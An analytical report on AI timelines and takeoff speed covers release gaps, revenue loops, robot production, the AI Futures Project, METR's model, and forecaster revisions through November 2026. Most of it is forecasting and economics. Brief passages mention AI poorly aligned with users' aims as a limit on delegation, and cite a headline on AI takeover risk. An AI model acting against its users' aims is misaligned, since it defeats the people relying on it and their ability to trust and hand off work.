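Progress looks more abrupt from outside an AI company than from inside. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026. The public heard about it six weeks later and could not use a model of its class until Fable 5 came out in June, three and a half months after staff began using the early version.

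A long gap between releases can make steady progress look like a jump. If a company's models improve by 16 points a year and it releases one every two months, each will score about 2.7 points higher than the last. If it releases nothing for six months, the next will score 8 points higher, the same as the jump to Mythos Preview, even though the company's rate of progress hasn't changed.

Release dates can also make a restricted model look further ahead than it was. *How good is Mythos?* points out that the trend dates other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in June, its lead of one or two months on the public index would have disappeared.

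The delay between a company having a model and selling one as good was still fairly short in 2026. Anthropic judged that Opus 5, released in late July, was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, which it had announced in early June. But a company's AI research speeds up with the models it has, whether or not it sells them. It could keep its best model for its own researchers because the model is dangerous, expensive to run or useful for rivals to learn from. If its research were moving twice as fast as before, holding a model back for six months would hide a year of progress at the old pace, and outsiders would see all of it on the day of release.

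## Would faster AI research transform the economy just as soon?

It probably would not. AI could take over most AI research several years before it changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Most other work is harder for AI to learn, and much of it needs machines that somebody has to build first.

In 2026, research at Anthropic was speeding up, but Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026) that the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market.

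### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI systems, and broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so AI research can accelerate even if broad capabilities don't. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration needs an extra term:

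*self-effect + narrow loop + change in pass-through > 1*

Pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities improve when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. The extra term is the percentage change in pass-through for each 1 percent gain in efficiency. It is negative if better algorithms help less and less with ordinary work.

Suppose the self-effect and the narrow loop add up to 1.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster, but the change in pass-through is −0.3. The total is then 0.9, and growth in broad capabilities slows down. With today's values set to 1, the example gives:

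| Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Pass-through | Growth rate of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

By the last row, algorithms improve four times as fast as today, while broad capabilities improve half as fast. Pass-through could fall like this if ordinary work depends on data that developers can't easily get, such as reliable feedback on open-ended tasks.

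Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would still affect the world outside AI companies. It would produce more results in mathematics and software and might bring new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

A narrow acceleration could also turn into a broad one. An AI system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it.

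Evidence on ordinary office work suggests that AI's broad capabilities are behind, but improving. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a person's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Eight months earlier, in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a colleague had tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. In one, an agent rebuilt the web page for an economic model but filled it with factual errors. The two tests used different tasks and grading, so their scores can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements also still needs somebody to find and fix the rest.

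### Do people and organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI a transformative technology. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

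Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example of a slow institution. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. As a made-up example, suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for discovery and seven for trials. Making discovery ten times as fast cuts the total only to 7.3 years, while halving the length of the trials cuts it to 6.5. This shows why they want to know whether drug testing itself can be made faster, for instance with computer simulations and different rules.

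Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still transform the world. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement brings a break with the past. Even then, Narayanan does not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly.

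The case against this view is that AI better than experts at everything would also be better at removing delays. It could design trials that need fewer patients, prepare the evidence that regulators ask for and reorganise companies around what AI can do. Firms that adapted slowly would lose customers to new ones built around AI. Many heads of AI companies hold a strong form of this argument and expect a century of progress within a few years.

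AI could also start changing physical work before robots can do it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI makes human workers more productive by directing them. An inexperienced worker with expert instructions for every step might do much of the work that now takes years of training.

These arguments are strongest where the delay comes from a shortage of skill or attention, and weaker where it comes from waiting for a patient's body to respond or from people who don't want the change. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Very capable AI would probably make the lag between automated research and its economic effects much shorter, but it couldn't remove the lag.

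### Does most of the value lie outside research?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs rather than by speeding up research. US labour productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 points of that to research and development, half of it privately funded and half publicly funded. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest.

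They estimate that the elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, roughly five times the elasticity for research. Doubling labour would then raise output by about 52 percent, and doubling research would raise it by about 9 percent. Other economists' estimates imply an elasticity of about 0.3 for research, in which case doubling research would raise output by 23 percent, still less than half the gain from doubling labour.

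But AI might increase research far more than it increases other work. At Erdil and Barnett's elasticities, a thousandfold increase in research would raise output about as much as a fourfold increase in all labour. If AI researchers are cheap to copy but robots are expensive, the thousandfold increase in research could come before the fourfold increase in labour. However, research needs laboratories as well as ideas, and nobody knows whether the elasticities would hold for changes that large.

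Erdil and Barnett also expect research jobs to be hard to automate. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. They concluded that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research completely.

That order looks less likely for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. By August 2026, Claude was leading part of Anthropic's research, while the wider labour market had hardly changed. Erdil and Barnett could still be right about medicine and other laboratory sciences. They could also be right that automating AI research would do little for the economy until AI spread to other work.

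The broad-automation view tends to lengthen timelines because AI has to master many kinds of work, and the economy then needs enough chips to run the AI workers. But people who hold this view can still disagree widely about the date. Erdil and Barnett, who wrote the argument for it together, discussed in *Disagreements on AGI timelines* when US economic growth would exceed 5 percent a year. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median was between 2055 and 2060, about 20 years later than Barnett's, which was between 2035 and 2040.

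In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected AI to take about 30 years to be able to do everything a remote worker can do. Tamay Besiroglu, who shares much of Erdil's outlook, suggested cutting that estimate by five years or 20 percent.

Erdil and Barnett have since left Epoch AI, and all these dates were forecast before the rapid progress of 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) includes Erdil and Besiroglu among the forecasters it tracks, and names Besiroglu as an exception to the general shift between 2023 and 2025 towards earlier dates. The disagreement is more about the order and speed of change than about what AI will eventually be able to do. In reply to a comment on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of its authors agreed that AI will eventually match or surpass people in virtually every domain.

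### When revenue pays for more chips

AI can speed up its own development without doing any research. Better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

*core loop + revenue loop through training compute and data + revenue loop through research compute > 1*

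In the core loop, better AI speeds up AI research, and the paper puts the strength of this feedback at about 0.6. It doesn't estimate the revenue loops, but its figures allow a rough estimate. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by about 8 percent (ln(3)/14). One percent more training compute adds about 0.065 points, which brings in about 0.5 percent more revenue to spend on further chips. The revenue loop through training compute therefore has a strength of about 0.5. Revenue also pays for experiments, and if experiment compute counts for half of research effort, this adds another 0.25.

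Better models probably caused only part of the growth in revenue, since customers also need time to adopt a product. The core loop may also be nearer 0.3, if labour is only half of research effort. The totals are:

| Share of revenue growth due to better models | Total if the core loop is 0.3 | Total if the core loop is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Half | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| One third | 0.6 | 0.9 |

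Revenue could therefore push a company past the threshold even if AI's help with research is too weak to do so alone. The calculation assumes the company can buy as many chips as it can afford at today's prices. One company can do that by outbidding others, but the industry as a whole has to wait for new factories.

The loop eases some shortages faster than others. Practice tasks are quicker to buy than new chip production lines, and developers can't always get permission to build, even with more money. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

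The loop that runs through the whole economy is still extremely weak. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues describe, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. ECI scores would rise by 42 points in that time at the recent pace, and together these figures give a loop strength of about 0.001. Revenue can therefore speed up AI progress before AI transforms the economy, but only while AI companies can still take a growing share of the world's spending.

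### How fast could robots follow?

Physical work shows how far production can lag behind capability. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

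Robot prices could fall much faster if production grew. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that a humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and that perhaps 10,000 are made each year. Todd assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent, which would bring it to about $11,000 at 10 million robots a year.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, asked how soon production could reach that level if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Dividing the world's annual output by the number each robot needs gives the most humanoids that factories could make:

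| Type of reducer | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Maximum humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Other industries need these parts too, so the real limits are lower. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and suppliers could expand. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China if money isn't a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

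If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. If each robot worked day and night and did as much as three people, 10 million robots would do the work of 30 million people, or 1.5 percent of a physical workforce of two billion.

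These estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build more robots. Forethought expects such robots to eventually make growth extremely fast, with the amount of physical labour perhaps doubling in days. They would also speed up AI itself by increasing the supply of energy and computing power. But even Forethought expects this industrial growth to start after the acceleration in AI research and to be slower at first.

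Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) gives separate milestones for AI research and for AI production, which includes chip factories, their suppliers and power plants. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can keep it going at all without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing all the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would increase its output. In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research was already very close to adequacy and might reach parity a couple of years after that.

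Ryan Greenblatt's median date for parity in AI production is nearly four years after his median for parity in AI research, according to *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*. This is an AI-written summary of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, in which Greenblatt explains his shorter timelines.

Others expect a much longer wait. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thought this was nearly imminent, while Lee thought it might never happen. They disagreed partly about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. If running a chip factory depends heavily on such knowledge, AI will have to learn on the factory floor, however quickly it improves its own algorithms.

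## What dates do forecasts that combine these factors give?

Forecasts that model both AI-accelerated research and limited compute mostly put the automation of AI research between 2027 and the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project moved to the early end of that range in November 2026, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Ege Erdil, a well-known sceptic, still has a median forecast of 2040 for the automation of all work.

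Those two dates are for different milestones, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, an Automated Coder comes first, then a Superhuman AI Researcher, then Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and finally superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. None of these is itself transformative AI, because AI must also change the world outside the laboratory to count as transformative.

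The table covers the main models. Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's later model, GATE, both start from the compute needed to match a human brain. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025 with supporting forecasting models. The AI Futures Model replaced those models in December 2025, and METR published a simplified version of it two months later.

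| Model | Main inputs | How AI speeds up research | Limits on compute | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Brain-based compute requirement | AI takes over more and more research tasks | Experiments need compute | Artificial general intelligence | 2040; late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data |
| GATE | Brain-based compute requirement | The same, plus feedback from the wider economy | Experiments need compute | Artificial general intelligence | 2034 |
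| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Time horizons | Large speedup before coding is fully automatic | Experiment compute left out | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028 |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Time horizons, compute, staff | Smaller speedup at first, then better choice of experiments | Experiments need compute, and its growth slows | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
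| METR's simpler model (February 2026) | Algorithmic efficiency, compute, staff | AI's share of research approaches 100 percent | Growth slows from 2029 | 99 percent of AI research automated | 2032 |
| AI Futures Model, fitted to METR's findings (November 2026) | As in December, plus the recent speedup | As in December | As in December | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027 |

### Why the new model gave later dates than AI 2027

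In *AI 2027*, AI companies automate coding and then reach superintelligence within a year, but most of its authors expected slower progress. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a co-author. Other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year. The post suggests reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

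The two sets of models are easiest to compare on the superhuman coder, an older milestone that is more demanding than the Automated Coder. It does the work of a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and come in 30 copies each. With Lifland's median parameters, the faster version of the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

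| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The largest delay came partly from correcting mistakes. The old model implicitly assumed that ideas don't get harder to find, so permanently doubling research output would permanently double the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help on the way to the milestone. The group acknowledges that these modelling changes moved its dates more than new evidence did.

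### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The first stage lasts until AI can do all of a company's coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then calculates when a leading company will have that much. Compute, staff and help from AI all affect the date.

The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. Once AI writes all the code, a company can run experiments as fast as its chips allow, so further speedups depend on choosing better experiments. In the model, this skill is research taste, which is close to what Anthropic calls research judgement. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, or if its taste improves quickly as effective compute grows.

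In the third stage, AI does all the research. Whether progress then accelerates without extra chips depends on three parameters:

- how much more value the best researchers get from each experiment than the median ones (about four times, in Lifland's August estimate)
- how fast AI's research taste improves with effective compute
- how fast ideas get harder to find

With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling of the speedup from AI takes 20 percent longer than the last if research taste is the only thing that improves. In 38 percent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. When doublings don't get faster, growth in compute can still get a company to superintelligence, but more slowly.

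In the model, labour and experiment compute are slight complements, with a median *ρ* of −0.15. If the two inputs had equal weight in the CES function, unlimited labour could speed up software progress about 100-fold on the same chips. Limited compute is therefore a much weaker constraint than in Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing, where the maximum speed-up was less than sixfold.

Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the model's results before giving their own forecasts. In December, Lifland moved the median date about a year and a half later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for data shortages, which the model leaves out. But Lifland shortened the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, because the model also omits AI's help with designing and making chips. Lifland put the chance that this step would take less than three years at 60 percent, up from the model's 43 percent.

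### One parameter can move the date by two decades

METR found that changing one parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. At a value of 1, each doubling requires the same increase in effective compute. Above 1, each requires a larger increase than the one before. Below 1, each requires a smaller increase, and the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress.

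The AI Futures Project prefers values below 1, because an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. This is a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, but it doesn't show when that will start. Kokotajlo's parameters gave an Automated Coder in 2029 with faster-than-exponential growth and in 2034 with purely exponential growth. The purely exponential forecast moved to 2030 when it used the four-month doubling time seen since 2024.

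The parameter matters so much because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo has asked whether a month at 80 percent reliability would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. Suppose the best 80 percent horizon was three hours in September 2026, the next doubling takes four months and effective compute grows steadily. The wait, in years, is then:

| Horizon needed | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% slower |
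|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| One year | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 years | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 |

The required horizon hardly matters if doublings get quicker, since even an infinite horizon is only 3.3 years away, but if they get slower, requiring a century instead of a month adds more than nine years. Measurements up to 2026 don't show which will happen, because the recent acceleration could come from a temporary boom in reinforcement learning.

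### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa wrote METR's version partly to avoid this problem. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It adds automation to the Jones model:

*ΔA = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)*

*A* is again algorithmic efficiency, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and compute matter, and *β* sets how fast ideas get harder to find.

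The automated share rises along an S-shaped curve:

*f = σ(v × ln(C × A / E))*

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the share it can do rises as effective compute grows. Kwa assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise the share from 50 to 73 percent. This factor and *β* are the two inputs that affect the date most.

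Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the research and that better performance on one task can't make up for slow work on another. The median simulation still reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research as in early 2026.

The model's date depends mostly on existing trends and very little on AI speeding up its own development. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do about 38 percent of research tasks in January 2026. Algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. By a rough calculation, if that rate continued, the share of tasks AI could do would reach 99 percent in autumn 2031.

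Growth in compute accounts for most of the increase in research output in this model. Raising automation from 38 to 99 percent gives each remaining task about 60 times as much human labour, but with a middle value of 0.2 for *α*, research output only slightly more than doubles. Compute grows roughly 1,000-fold by 2035, which raises research output more than a hundredfold. A deeper slowdown in chip production than Kwa assumed would therefore matter more than a smaller-than-expected gain in labour from automation.

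Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. Kwa described a wall as something like slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, with no new architecture and no new way to turn spending into better models. Epoch AI's supply figures suggest something close to that slower growth, so a wall is not a remote possibility.

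### The April and August revisions

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The project attributes the changes mainly to newer time-horizon measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for the Automated Coder after seeing Claude Opus 4.6.

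The August revision changed the method more than the dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives to time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers:

*U − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/T)*

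*U₀* is today's uplift, *t* is the time from now, and *T* is the time it takes for the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, to double. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

This method is less sensitive to uncertainty about the current uplift. Starting from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring brings the date forward to autumn 2027, while starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, delays it only to spring 2030. However, the doubling time is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic's surveys implied about two months and Kokotajlo's figure of five months partly reflects other researchers' judgement.

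Kokotajlo also estimated dates by comparing actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. The scenario came out 21 months before the start of 2027, when its takeoff begins. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months of progress would take 32 months, so the takeoff would begin in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75 percent, the August revision put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

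Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, was more cautious. The model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 with Halstead's parameters. Halstead lowered this to 60 percent, partly because AI's unreliable judgement or poor alignment with its users' aims might start to limit how much work companies can hand over to it.

The August revision also made clear that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Until then, the forecasters hadn't agreed on whether to allow for governments or companies slowing it down, so their earlier dates are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

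### The November forecast

METR's report came out less than three months later, and Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent. They calculate that the speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas in August they had found AI's contribution to research to be well behind the scenario.

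They responded with several new forecasts of the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Each extra ECI point keeps adding more to the speedup | July or December 2027 |
| AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
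| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software progress accelerates by itself | During 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028.

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use the same few measurements from Anthropic. The earliest date also comes from the most unusual simulations. In the simulations that match the speedup, AI typically already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the August revision mentions, give this some support. They indicated that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable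 answers. But in Anthropic's test earlier in the year, Claude rarely improved on researchers' decisions that were already good.

The modellers haven't settled why their model missed the speedup. They considered wrong parameter values and flaws in the model's structure. One leading candidate concerns coding by AI close to the Automated Coder level. Kokotajlo's August inputs suggest a simpler cause. He assumed an uplift of 2 with a five-month doubling time, which grows to only about 2.5 by mid-November. Even if that uplift applied to all research labour, the Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights would make overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Either AI was already helping researchers far more than Kokotajlo had assumed, or the figure of 1.7 is too high.

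Keeping only the simulations that match a speedup of 1.7 treats that figure as a fact. The model gave such a speedup a 4 percent chance, or odds of 24 to 1 against, so the evidence would have to be more than 24 times as probable with the speedup as without it to make the speedup more likely than not. METR's report may not be that strong, since METR itself would not be surprised by an overall factor of 1.3. But the model had been running for less than a year, so its 4 percent did not deserve much confidence. A forecast between August's and November's would be easier to defend than either.

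### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra reads the same report as pointing to even earlier dates, arguing that if better AI keeps speeding up the researchers who improve it, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, suppose AI progress starts at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles each time AI makes what used to be a year's progress. The first year's worth of progress would take six months, the next three months and the one after that six weeks. If this continued, infinitely many years' worth of progress would fit into twelve months.

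Small changes to the assumptions give a very different result. If the pace rises by only 20 percent with each year's worth of progress at the old pace, the same series takes three years. If ideas get harder to find as fast as AI improves, the pace doesn't rise at all. Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on self-sustaining acceleration, and most estimates of the feedback loop's strength fall short of that. Cotra presents the conclusion as what follows if acceleration compounds, not as a forecast.

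In an interview on 16 November, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that METR's finding and hundreds of new mathematical results from AI within about a month had changed Christiano's view.

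Dwarkesh Patel's timeline shortened by more, and in less time. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, Patel thought AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Besides mathematics, Patel cites the rise in coding-agent use at OpenAI, where the heaviest tenth of users among its researchers went from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. That increase shows how much those researchers value the agents, but not how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

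### Forecasters with later dates

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts much of this evidence but expects a slower path. In a late November debate with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that software progress would accelerate by itself over the next three years, with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high odds of a feedback loop that continues through many powers of ten before it fades.

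Erdil has also moved to earlier dates. In April 2025, he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker can by around 2045, then about 20 years away. His 2040 median is for full automation, which should be at least as hard, and it is only about 14 years away. The two debaters agreed on more than Patel had expected, and they thought their probabilities were close enough that either would justify preparing now.

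Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to how others used METR's report. METR studied the automation of AI research, which many people with long timelines accept could happen soon. They doubt the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts in every field, because it may need data that AI companies can't easily collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. This is a strong objection to the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent estimate, but not to its forecast for AI research.

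Tadepalli also doubts the large uplifts that staff report. Earlier, Tadepalli had used an uplift of 7 to explain what METR found. With Greenblatt's exponents, that makes AI as valuable as most of a company's chips:

*share of experiment compute kept = 7^(−0.55/0.45) ≈ 9%*

One calculation implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91 percent of its experiment compute than give up AI, and a similar one implies that it would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects that few Anthropic employees would agree.

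OpenAI asked its own researchers a version of this question. The median respondent would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answers leave out what earlier AI had contributed. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher.

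Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence. Its best public models were far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's in spring 2026 but had largely caught up by November. If better internal AI had become the main source of progress, Anthropic and OpenAI should have widened their lead. But Google's large supply of chips could also explain the recovery, and outsiders can't compare the companies' unreleased models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

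Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, falls between the two camps, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz also thinks some people are overreacting, and that many were only catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier.

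| Forecaster, November 2026 | Milestone | Forecast | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Yes |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly 2027 | Not stated |
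| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | Yes, for the end of 2028 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Not stated |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Not stated |

### How well have forecasters done so far?

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared past forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low.

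Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025, Todd argued there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, which many readers dismissed as hype. Todd's extrapolation put the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, at 32 percent by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 percent by September. In January, Cotra gave an 80 percent chance that the best time horizon would be below about 40 hours at the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

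AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect what they predicted within six months to take six to 18 months.

This record is a reason to take early dates seriously, but Todd scored forecasts over a single period, in which progress happened to speed up. Forecasters who expect fast progress might do badly if chips run short. The forecasts were also mostly about benchmarks and revenue. Nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of fully automated research, let alone of transformative AI.

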